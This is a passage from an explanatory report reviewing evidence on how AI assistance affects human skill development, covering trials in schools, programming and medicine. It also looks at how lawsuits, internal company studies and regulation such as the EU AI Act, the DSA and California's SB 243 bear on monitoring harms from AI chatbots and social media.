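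*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) uses a similar sequence with logic puzzles, testing people before and after a phase in which they could ask for AI help. People asked more often when help cost them less, and those who asked did worse once help was unavailable. But people chose whether to ask, so those who did may have been the ones who found the puzzles hardest.

Each effect can be a gain or a loss, which gives four combinations. Imagine students who write letters in French with a chatbot, compared with similar students who write them without one:

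| | Later writes better French without AI | Later writes worse French without AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Writes better letters with AI** | The chatbot explains each mistake, and the student stops making it | The chatbot rewrites each letter, and the student copies it out |
| **Writes worse letters with AI** | The chatbot gives only hints, so the letters contain more mistakes but the student learns from them | The chatbot explains the grammar wrongly, and the student believes it |

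"Worse" here means worse than the control group. If students without the chatbot improve from 40% to 60% on a test and students with it improve from 40% to 50%, the chatbot users did worse but still learned something. Failing to acquire a skill is also different from losing one, so a trial on students provides little evidence about experienced doctors.

### Practice and exams in a Turkish high school

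*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) used this design with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey. In autumn 2023, about 50 classes had four 90-minute maths sessions each. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam without notes or laptops. During practice, some classes had only their books and notes, some had a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, and some had a tutor based on the same model. The researchers gave the tutor the correct solutions and a list of common mistakes, and told it to offer hints instead of answers.

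| Group | Practice score | Exam score, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| Guarded tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

Each AI group's score is the control group's average plus the estimated effect of that group's tool. Bastani and colleagues report that the plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%, relative to the control group. The exam loss was 5.4 marks out of 100, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 10.

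The plain chatbot more likely harmed learning because students copied its answers without working anything out than because its errors misled them. When Bastani and colleagues repeatedly asked it for the answers to the practice problems, it was right only 51% of the time. To distinguish the two explanations, they matched each exam problem to a similar practice problem. On problems where the chatbot made more logical errors, students' practice scores were much lower, but the harm to their exam scores was not clearly greater. A more accurate chatbot would therefore not necessarily have helped.

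The guarded tutor more than doubled practice scores but left exam scores almost unchanged, so practice scores were a poor measure of learning even with a carefully designed tool. Students also misjudged their own results. Those who used the plain chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those who used the guarded tutor thought they had done better in the exam.

The exam came straight after practice, so the trial cannot show whether the loss lasted. Unlike the plain chatbot, the tutor had the solutions and withheld them, and the trial did not test these two differences separately.

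### Tests days or weeks later

Later trials have left more time before the test. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), computer science undergraduates solved coding problems with or without ChatGPT. Those who used ChatGPT did better on the problems but scored lower on a quiz about the same problems two days later. The analysis included only 55 students, and the quiz tested what they remembered about those problems more than whether they could solve new ones.

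The loss may last longer than two days. *AI chatbot use can hinder students' knowledge retention* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Andre Barcaui, who gave students a surprise test after 45 days. Those who had studied with ChatGPT averaged 57.5%, compared with 68.5% for those who had used traditional methods.

But using AI can also improve what people can do without it. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Students in a randomly chosen half of the computer labs could use AI. Then, without AI, all the students answered five questions, and about a week later they took another test and wrote another essay.

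| | Effect of being allowed to use AI |
|---|---|
| Quality of the essay written with AI | Small and uncertain gain |
| Test straight afterwards, without AI | +6.7 percentage points (0.27 standard deviations) |
| Test a week later, without AI | +5.1 percentage points |
| Essay a week later, without AI | Clearer style and more relevant content |

A gain of 6.7 percentage points on a five-question test is about one extra correct answer for every three students. Students who were allowed AI also broke the rules of the first test more often, but the researchers estimate that this explains at most a modest part of the gain.

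These results are consistent with the Turkish ones if the effect depends on which part of the work the AI takes over. In Turkey, the chatbot could solve the same kind of problems that were on the exam. In the essay trial, the test covered facts and concepts, and students with AI spent 12% less time writing and 10% more time reading and searching. They may have handed some of the drafting to the AI and used the time to study.

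How people use AI may also matter. Contractor and Reyes looked at students' conversations with a chatbot and found that the gains lasted among those who mostly asked for explanations. Among those who had the chatbot write for them, the improvement in their first essays disappeared once they wrote alone. The students chose how to use the chatbot, so those who asked for explanations may have been more capable to begin with. A trial that Contractor and Reyes cite avoids this problem by randomly assigning 95 undergraduates to review construction engineering with slides alone, with an AI assistant, or with an assistant and a framework for asking it questions. On a test without AI, the assistant alone had almost no effect (0.09 standard deviations), while the assistant with the framework raised scores by 0.86 standard deviations.

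Short trials usually fix how long people study, but students who always have a tutor available may stop doing other coursework. Liu, Sweet and colleagues tested this with 2,379 undergraduates at the University of Maryland in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor*. Compared with other sections of the same course, sections with an AI tutor had final grades 0.37 standard deviations lower and participation in the course's online learning system 0.90 standard deviations lower. Across all courses, the estimated fall in grades was 0.29 standard deviations and was not statistically significant. The trial involved only 30 instructors, so a few unusual ones could have affected the estimates.

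Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, contrasts this trial with one in which a little maths practice with AI may have helped struggling middle-school students. The results give no single answer to whether AI tutors help people learn. A school choosing an AI tutor would need evidence from similar tools and similar students, including a final test that the students take without AI.

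### Learning a new programming library

Programmers often have to learn on the job while trying to finish their work quickly. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several processes at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, and a randomly chosen half could use an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

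The AI group scored 4.15 points lower than the control group on the 27-point quiz (d = 0.74). The AI group was not significantly faster on average, partly because some participants spent up to 11 minutes on their questions to the assistant. Everyone in the AI group finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people in the control group ran out of time, so a comparison of the finished code alone would have favored the AI group.

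The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill that is especially useful for checking code an AI system has written. The control group had run into more errors and had to fix them unaided, which probably taught them how the library worked.

Quiz scores in the AI group varied with how people used the assistant. The four who had it write everything averaged 39%, while the seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65%. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach. Even the main result, from 52 people, is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations. The quiz also came immediately after the tasks, so it missed anything that people who delegated the work might have learned about the library later.

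*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) studied whether people also give up more easily after using AI. Participants solved fraction problems with or without an AI assistant. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning for the last three problems. In the first experiment, the AI group solved 57% of these three problems and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%.

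However, the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. This removed weak participants from the control group, but weak participants in the AI group could pass by copying answers. After all the exclusions, the control group had lost 26% of its members and the AI group only 3%. In a second experiment with 585 people, the researchers based exclusions on a test taken before anyone had AI. The AI group solved 71% of the final problems and the control group 77%, a difference of 6 percentage points, compared with 17 in the first experiment. This difference was still statistically significant, but the difference in skipping was not.

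People don't forget how to add fractions in 15 minutes, so the AI group had probably practised less, or lost interest when the help disappeared, especially since pay did not depend on correct answers. Researchers would have to follow AI users for months to find out whether such effects build up.

### Experienced developers who thought they were faster

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial in early 2025 to measure how AI affected experienced developers' speed. As Dubach summarises it, 16 developers did 246 real tasks on open-source software projects, and the researchers randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. Fortune reports that the developers had expected AI to speed them up. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, but afterwards the developers believed AI had saved them 20% of their time.

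The result describes 16 developers using the tools of early 2025, so it is now mainly of historical interest. It still matters for measurement because the developers were wrong about both the direction and the size of the effect. Waiting for an assistant to write code may feel less tiring than writing it, and people may mistake less effort for less time.

Some self-reports are more accurate. In the trial by Contractor and Reyes, students who had used AI estimated its effect on their scores fairly accurately, while students without AI overestimated it. The programmers who learned Trio without AI correctly reported learning more. But nobody could have known which reports were accurate without measuring the outcome, and the same is true of Claude users' ratings of their own capability.

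### When people refuse to work without AI

METR began a new trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, including ten from the original group, and over 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI (from 38% less to 9% more) and the new recruits 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Neither result is statistically significant.

METR considers the new data unreliable, mainly because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. More developers refused to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI. The trial also paid $50 an hour, down from $150. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

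For example, a developer might have ten tasks that would each take an hour without AI. AI would halve the time for four of them and make no difference to the other six, saving 20% of the total time. But if the developer submits only those six to the trial, it will show no time saved.

The time spent on a task also became harder to measure, because some developers worked on something else while an AI agent finished it, and some ran several agents at once. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but calls its data very weak evidence of the size of the increase.

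According to The Next Web, METR used a survey in May 2026. A survey can include people who would never work without AI, but it relies on self-reports, which were wrong in the first trial. METR is also considering shorter trials with higher pay, and trials in which everyone does the same fixed tasks. Fixed tasks would stop developers from withholding the tasks best suited to AI, but developers could still refuse to take part.

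Someone who refuses to work without AI may have lost confidence in their own skill, or may have found that AI saves a lot of time. METR's interviews mostly support the second explanation, but the trial did not test unaided skill.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The most discussed evidence that experts lose skills concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI systems can highlight possible growths on the screen. Researchers measure doctors' performance by the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* explains that higher detection rates reduce patients' later risk of bowel cancer and death.

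In a 2025 study, Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and after the centres introduced AI. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that, in 1,443 examinations by 19 experienced doctors, the detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Critics mainly object that the study wasn't randomised. The review points out that the season, longer-term trends or a change in the mix of patients might explain the fall. Staff may also have started using AI for patients they considered more likely to have growths, which would leave lower-risk patients in the group without AI.

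HMP Global Learning Network reports that the odds of finding an adenoma were 3.6 times as high in patients aged 60 or over as in younger ones. If doctors found adenomas in 15% of younger patients, they would find them in about 39% of older ones. The share of older patients would then have to drop from 56% to roughly 31% to produce the whole fall. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, so some other characteristic, such as the reason for the examination, would need to have a similarly strong effect and change about as much. That would be a large change in six months, but it is possible, and several smaller changes could together have the same result.

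Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may have kept their skill but looked less carefully because they were used to a system that would alert them. A hospital could test this by switching the AI off for several weeks. If detection recovered quickly, that would suggest the doctors had only been paying less attention, while a slow or incomplete recovery would be better evidence of lost skill.

Beginners may react differently from experts. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors trained with AI went on to do better on measures of quality than those trained conventionally. But the study included only six doctors, so one or two talented trainees could account for the difference.

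An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre raises a further question, which is whether a loss of unaided skill matters if doctors and AI together find more cancers. The answer depends partly on how often doctors work without AI. Suppose that detection was 28% before AI, and is now 34% with it and 22% without it. A hospital that uses AI for a share s of its examinations will detect adenomas in:

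34 × s + 22 × (1 − s) percent of them

This equals the original 28% when s is 0.5. A hospital would detect more adenomas than before if it used AI for 90% of examinations, and fewer if it used AI for 20%. The 34% is invented, and some non-randomised studies cast doubt on whether these systems raise detection in everyday practice.

### AI advice for clinicians in Kenya

Detection rates are still an intermediate measure, because patients care about whether they get ill. Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, tested an AI system called AI Consult, which reads a clinician's notes during a visit and warns of possible mistakes. A study of about 40,000 visits found that clinicians with AI Consult wrote more complete notes and made fewer errors in diagnosis and treatment. A later randomised trial tested whether patients did better.

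*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma in medicine, to work with or without AI Consult. The main analysis covered 9,347 patients at 16 clinics between April and July 2025. Experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

| Outcome | With AI | Without AI | Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
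|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failed | 2.2% | 2.0% | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
| Diagnosis appropriate | Better ratings | | 1.74 (1.28 to 2.36) |
| Treatment plan appropriate | Better ratings | | 1.71 (1.25 to 2.34) |

The AI group did slightly worse in the raw percentages, but the odds ratio of 0.77 favours AI because it adjusts for differences between clinics and between clinical officers. At one clinic, 329 of 353 patients were in the AI group, while at another, only 90 of 675 were. If the first clinic had sicker patients, the raw percentages would make AI's effect look worse than it was. Either way, the difference was not statistically significant.

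Better decisions on paper therefore did not lead to a detectable improvement in patients' health. One reason may be that few treatments failed even without AI. The estimated effect of AI ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, so a modest benefit is possible. Deaths and hospital stays were rarer still, and the researchers say detecting modest differences in them could take over 100,000 patients.

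Clinicians also often failed to make full use of good advice, as did members of the public who asked chatbots for medical advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the system's most serious warnings and rated 92% of them as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed 19.5% and partly followed 57.3%. The experts judged that 72% of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow the advice were unjustified.

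The trial measured care with AI but did not test what clinicians could do without it. Agweyu and colleagues warn that relying on AI Consult for a long time could weaken clinicians' skills. They could test this cheaply by giving both groups the same written cases at the end of a trial, with the system switched off.

### Measuring skill when everyone uses AI

A quick gain can hide a slow loss. Imagine that AI raises a worker's output by 20% immediately, while their own skill falls by 1% a month. If assisted output falls in proportion to skill, it will compare with the original output as follows:

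after 3 months: 1.20 × 0.99³ = 1.16

after 18 months: 1.20 × 0.99¹⁸ = 1.00

A three-month trial would show a gain of 16%, even though the gain would disappear entirely within a year and a half. The loss would matter less if the AI had made the fading skill unnecessary, as calculators did for much long division. Researchers therefore have to decide which skills people still need, such as finding errors, before they design the test.

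People who agree to work without AI may still use it. When Shen and Tamkin first tried out their experiment, about a third of the control group used AI against the rules. Stricter instructions reduced this only to about a quarter, so the researchers changed recruitment platform and checked recordings of participants' screens. Cheating during practice makes the groups more alike, which can hide a real effect. If people also cheat on the final test, it no longer measures unaided skill.

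*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that companies' usage data cover huge numbers of people but mostly show them using skills they already have. Trials can show whether people are acquiring new skills, but only on a small scale.

Researchers can study more people by using results from supervised exams. FutureEd describes records from ALEKS, an online maths programme that colleges use for placement tests. Before ChatGPT's release, students who practised more usually did better when they retook the test. Afterwards, students got more word problems right in unsupervised practice but did substantially worse on the same kinds of problem in supervised tests. This matches the pattern in the Turkish high school. But the comparison involves different students in different years, and the later ones may have missed more school during the pandemic.

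When people won't give up AI, researchers can still randomise which kind they use. They could assign programmers either to an assistant that writes code or to one that first asks them to find the error, then test both groups without AI every few months. This would show which assistant preserves more skill, but not whether either is better than none. An employer could also give a random sample of staff the same supervised test each year. A hospital could turn off the AI for a small, randomly chosen share of colonoscopies and have a second doctor check the recordings for missed growths. The hospital could then track how well doctors detect growths without AI, and patients wouldn't have to depend on one doctor's skill.

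## Incident reports, internal company studies and duties to monitor

The studies described so far follow a group of users to see how they fare, while families, doctors and courts usually start with someone who has already come to harm and look back at what led to it. Their evidence can be far more detailed than survey data. Lawsuits have also made public some of the research companies did on their own users.

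### What a single case can establish

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. They say in their complaint that he started using the chatbot for schoolwork in autumn 2024 and later confided in it about his distress. They also say that OpenAI's monitoring software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, and that the weekly count rose from two or three in December to more than 20 by April.

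OpenAI denied responsibility. It told the court that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help and that his suicidal thoughts had begun several years before he used it. The company had publicly acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

A record like this can establish the order of events. If the complaint is accurate, the software detected signs of distress many times over several months while the conversations continued. Together with the company's statement, this shows how a safeguard that works in a brief test might fail later, which is reason enough to test long conversations. But the record cannot show what would have happened if he had used a different chatbot or none, and it leaves out most of the rest of his life.

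Clinical case reports add a doctor's examination and the patient's medical history. When doctors suspect that a drug has caused a symptom, they check whether the symptom goes away when the patient stops taking the drug and returns if the patient resumes. This is harder with chatbots, because a patient who enters hospital with delusions may lose access to the chatbot, start medication and catch up on sleep in the same week. If the patient recovers, doctors can't tell which change helped. They also could not ethically give the chatbot back just to see whether the delusions return.

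No collection of cases can show how common a harm is. If 10 million teenagers use a chatbot and 8 in every 100,000 teenagers die by suicide each year, about 800 of the users would die in a year even if the chatbot had no effect. If it raised the risk by 5%, there would be 40 more deaths, and nobody could identify those 40 by reading all 840 case files. If it instead lowered the risk by 5%, the 40 deaths it prevented would leave no files. OpenAI's published rates of sensitive conversations don't show how common harm is either, because they count people in distress, not people whom the chatbot harmed or helped.

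The number of known cases also depends on publicity. After one widely reported lawsuit, other families may look through a relative's conversations for the first time, and lawyers may look for clients. Lawsuits could therefore rise sharply without any rise in harm.

### Meta's unpublished deactivation study

In US lawsuits, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial, a process called discovery. School districts suing Meta used discovery to obtain documents about Project Mercury, an internal study of what happens when people stop using Facebook. According to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025), Meta's scientists worked on the study in 2020 with the survey firm Nielsen. According to the documents, people who stopped for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely, and compared themselves less with others.

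The plaintiffs say that Meta then called off further work, never disclosed the results and "lied to Congress about what it knew" (quoted in Legal Reader's *Lawsuit*, 2025). They cite an employee who insisted that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Meta says that it stopped the study because the methods were flawed, according to HackerNoon's summary of Reuters reporting. Internally, it said that the "existing media narrative" about Meta had tainted the findings.

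That objection has some merit, because people who have read that Facebook is bad for them may expect to feel better without it and answer accordingly. But the same problem affects every deactivation experiment, including published ones, and Meta could have published the study with a warning or run a better one. The reported direction of the effect is also unsurprising, since published trials of giving up Facebook found the same. If Mercury found an effect as small as the 0.06 standard deviations in the later trial by Allcott and colleagues, it would support modest concern about Facebook, whereas an effect of half a standard deviation would be alarming.

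Unpublished studies also distort the evidence that everyone else relies on. Imagine three equally large studies that find effects of 0.10, 0.05 and 0:

all three studies: (0.10 + 0.05 + 0) / 3 = 0.05

without the least favourable one: (0.05 + 0) / 2 = 0.025

By withholding one study, a company would halve the apparent effect, even if the two it published were honest and well designed.

### What the New Mexico case revealed

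New Mexico's attorney general sued Meta in 2023, accusing it of misleading the public about risks to children and of creating a public nuisance. The judge's ruling of 6 August 2026, New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), describes several internal presentations:

- In August 2022, Meta researchers reported that 18.3% of teenagers who used Instagram in a given week showed behaviours associated with problematic use. They also reported that 7.4% used it at times that would probably cut into most people's sleep.
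- In June 2023, researchers reported that younger users were the most likely to feel that the app interfered with their lives.
- A presentation from May 2020 linked fewer notifications to fewer sessions and less time spent on Instagram.

In March 2024, Instagram had 195,453 monthly users aged 13 to 17 in New Mexico. If 7.4% of them used it late at night, that would be about 14,000 teenagers. This figure helps in deciding where to look for harm, but it measures behaviour rather than outcomes. Some of those teenagers would have been awake anyway. To find out how many, Meta would have had to change what a randomly chosen group could do on Instagram at night and ask about their sleep.

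In March 2026, a jury decided the first part of the case, finding 75,000 violations of the state's consumer law and imposing the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, for a total of $375 million. The judge had told jurors to estimate how many people under 18 used the platform because they were not properly informed of the alleged risks, or would have stayed away if they had been, so the 75,000 could include teenagers who suffered no harm.

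The judge decided the second part himself. Tech Policy Press quotes his conclusion that Meta's platforms are "a significant contributing cause" of a mental health crisis among the state's teenagers. He relied partly on trends, reporting, for example, that persistent sadness or hopelessness among older pupils was 16% higher in 2023 than in 2013. He also cited testimony from psychiatrists and other experts, and warnings from the US Surgeon General.

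Trends are weak evidence of cause, because many other things changed over the same decade. The court acknowledged that poverty, violence, family and genes also affect mental health. The experts' testimony adds knowledge that a trend line can't provide, but clinicians mostly see young people who are already unwell. The ruling is still compatible with the small average effects found in trials, because those trials mostly followed adults for a few weeks, while the court was considering teenagers who may have used Instagram for years. A judge also has to decide with the evidence available, and "significant contributing cause" is a legal conclusion that doesn't specify how much better off teenagers would have been without the platforms. The documents are stronger evidence of what Meta had measured than of how much harm it caused.

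### How the other trials of 2026 ended

A Los Angeles jury found on 25 March that Meta and YouTube had harmed a young user (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026). In June, the judge refused the companies' request to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). Meta then appealed (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026).

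Most of the other cases ended without a verdict. Gizmodo reports that Meta, Snap, YouTube and TikTok all settled with a school district less than a month before trial. In July, a Florida teenager dropped his case against Meta days before the trial was due to start, after the other three companies had settled with him (Constantin, 2026, *Meta avoids second social media addiction trial as teenage plaintiff drops case*). Meta also settled with another teenager during a trial in October, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026).

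The largest settlement came on 26 August, days into the trial of a case that four states had brought in Oakland, California. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Meta settled with 52 attorneys general and admitted no wrongdoing. Meta (2026) puts the payment at about $18 billion over ten years, of which roughly $5.3 billion depends on YouTube and TikTok accepting similar terms. The settlement does not resolve thousands of lawsuits by individuals and school districts (EPIC, 2026, *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms*).

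None of these settlements shows whether the claims were true. A company may settle because it expects to lose, or because it wants to avoid further publicity and the cost of a trial. Plaintiffs may settle because their evidence is weak, or because they need the money sooner.

Meta's new obligations matter more for measurement than the payment. Once a court approves the agreement, teenagers in the participating states will have a default limit of two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined, and the apps will block most features between midnight and 6 a.m. An independent auditor will check Meta's compliance every year for five years. Meta will also share data from consenting users with a new research foundation that will study teenagers' wellbeing.

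The auditor will have access to Meta's staff, systems and raw data. But Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta employee who testified at the trial, wants someone independent to measure the harm that young people experience, which would require different data. An auditor can confirm from Meta's records that the night-time block works, but only teenagers or their parents can say whether the teenagers sleep better. Some teenagers may switch to TikTok instead.

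Researchers could find out by comparing changes in teenagers' sleep in Florida and New Mexico, which did not join the settlement, with changes in the other states, as others did with programmers during Italy's ChatGPT ban. Two states make a small comparison group, though, and New Mexico's judge has ordered separate remedies there, including a limit of 90 hours a month for under-18s and restrictions on AI chatbots. Education Week (2026) notes that nobody yet knows how effective these remedies would be, that Meta has no deadline to introduce them and that the company plans to appeal. Meta could produce much better evidence by introducing each new feature for a randomly chosen half of teenagers a few months before the rest.

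The New Mexico ruling also orders Meta to pay $567 million towards repairing the damage. Of this, $420 million will go to treatment for young people, according to Michigan Public's *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026). If the state records how patients are doing before and after treatment, it will learn something about the treatment but little about what made them unwell.

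### Who must measure or report what

Several laws and official inquiries now require companies to monitor their products or describe how they do so. The main European Union laws are the AI Act and the Digital Services Act (DSA), which covers online platforms. In the United States, California's SB 243 covers companion chatbots. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, has also ordered companies to answer questions about these chatbots.

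| Rule | Who is covered | Main duty | Dates | Must companies measure users' outcomes over time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Monitor performance after release and report serious incidents | Originally from August 2026; EU negotiators provisionally agreed in May 2026 to delay this to December 2027 or later | No, only performance, compliance and incidents |
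| EU DSA | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Assess risks every year and give approved researchers access to data | First assessments in 2023; access to non-public data since October 2025 | Partly: they must assess effects on wellbeing but need not follow users |
| California SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | Follow and publish a protocol for suicidal content; report crisis referrals | In force since January 2026; yearly reports from July 2027 | No, only procedures and a count of referrals |
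| FTC orders | Seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's developer | Explain how they test and monitor for harm | Issued in September 2025 | No, they must only describe what they do |

The AI Act classes systems that select job applicants or grade students as high-risk, but it would not normally class a companion chatbot that way. Providers of high-risk systems must collect data on how each system performs throughout its life and check that it still complies with the law. They must also report serious incidents, which include deaths and serious harm to someone's health, usually within 15 days. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents since August 2025. If a student gradually became worse at writing, that would not count as a serious incident under either duty.

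The DSA comes closest to requiring evidence about outcomes. Large platforms must assess, among other risks, serious negative effects on people's physical and mental wellbeing. But the companies choose much of the evidence themselves, and a company could rely on counts of harmful posts without asking any users how they are. Researchers can apply for non-public data to study these risks if they meet conditions on funding, security and independence. Such data could show what teenagers saw on a platform over a year, but researchers would still need to survey the same teenagers to measure changes in loneliness or sleep.

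The DSA's coverage of chatbots is less clear, because lawmakers wrote it for platforms and search engines. OpenAI reported in 2025 that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU, well above the threshold. Even if the duties apply to the search feature, they may not cover conversations that don't use it, such as one about a user's divorce.

California's law more specifically requires operators to tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service, and to describe their procedures for handling suicidal thoughts. If an operator reports 10,000 referrals one year and 20,000 the next, it may have gained users, its software may have become better at detecting distress, or more of its users may be in crisis. The law doesn't require operators to report how many users they have or to find out whether anyone called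 the crisis service. Reporting the number of users would be easy and would make the referral count much more useful.

The FTC asked the seven companies how they measure, test and monitor for negative effects before and after release, particularly on children. This is the right question, but a company can answer it without ever having followed its users for more than a week. The FTC can use such orders to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The public may wait a long time for the results, since the FTC sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its staff's report in September 2024.

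### Why monitoring is difficult

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held three workshops on monitoring deployed AI systems in 2025. About 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies took part. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) summarises what participants said, along with 87 papers. It records expert opinion, so it shows which problems people encounter but not how often.

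Participants said that companies know too little about how people change their behaviour after using AI, or even who the users are. A chatbot that is safe for office workers may not be safe for children. Asking users directly is hard because most people ignore pop-up surveys, and those who answer may be mainly the unhappy ones. One participant complained that an organisation can take months to approve even a study that is exempt from the usual rules on research with people. By then, the company may have replaced the model.

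Following users for a long time also means keeping more records and waiting longer for results. Participants wanted monitoring to be cheap enough for companies to do, and some said that companies have little incentive to look for harm or report it. Companies also lack agreed ways to measure benefits, so even a willing company might produce a long list of harms without any measured benefits to compare them with.

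Incident databases use different criteria, and one participant said that current monitoring depends heavily on what the news covers. Rao and colleagues also raise the problem of harm spread so thinly over thousands of people that nobody can detect it in any one of them. In the sycophancy trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, for example, no participant could have reported the small difference in social satisfaction that appeared in the group averages. A randomised trial might detect a change like this that a database of thousands of dramatic cases could miss, but the trial might miss those cases. Complaints also tend to reveal abrupt changes, such as the April 2025 GPT-4o update, but not slow ones.

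### Privacy and independence

To follow people over time, researchers have to recognise the same person months later and connect what they said to a chatbot with how they are doing, which could expose very private information. Removing names is not enough to prevent this. Rao and colleagues warn that the times and details in an incident report may still reveal who someone is. Deleting conversations after a few weeks protects users, but it also destroys the record a family or researcher would need to reconstruct a harm that developed over a year.

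Researchers can reduce this conflict by dividing the data. A university could hold users' survey answers while the company keeps their conversations, with a random code linking the two. The company would run the researchers' analysis on its own computers and release only results for large groups. This would keep outsiders from reading conversations and company staff from seeing an individual's answers about loneliness. The researchers would have to trust the company to run the analysis correctly, so an auditor should be able to repeat it.

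Consent is a harder problem because it affects who takes part. Meta's new foundation will receive data only from users who agree. If younger teenagers also need a parent's permission, those who hide their use from their parents will probably be missing, and they may be the ones at greatest risk. To estimate the bias, the foundation could ask a random sample of teenagers an anonymous question about sleep before requesting their data, then compare the answers of those who agree and those who refuse. Collecting everyone's data without permission would avoid the bias, but it would be a serious intrusion and might make people less willing to confide in anyone online.

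Outside researchers also face a choice between access and independence. Those who work with a company can use its records and run randomised experiments on its product, but the company may decide what they study or stop the work, as Meta stopped Project Mercury. Researchers who work without the company's help can publish what they like, but they usually have to recruit their own participants or build their own chatbot. A good compromise is the arrangement in the 2020 Facebook and Instagram deactivation trial, in which Meta's staff took part but the company could not block publication. Researchers also need a say in the questions, because a company that cannot block publication could still rule out the studies most likely to embarrass it.

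Disclosure in court can make companies more reluctant to do research. Platformer reports that Meta sharply cut its internal research and data sharing after Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked documents in 2021. The documents that survived later helped New Mexico win its case, and another company might conclude that it is safer not to study whether its users are lonely. Keeping such research secret would protect companies from embarrassment at their users' expense. It would be better to require every large provider to make the measurements. A company would then gain nothing by remaining ignorant, and the one that looks hardest for harm wouldn't be the only one with evidence to hand over.
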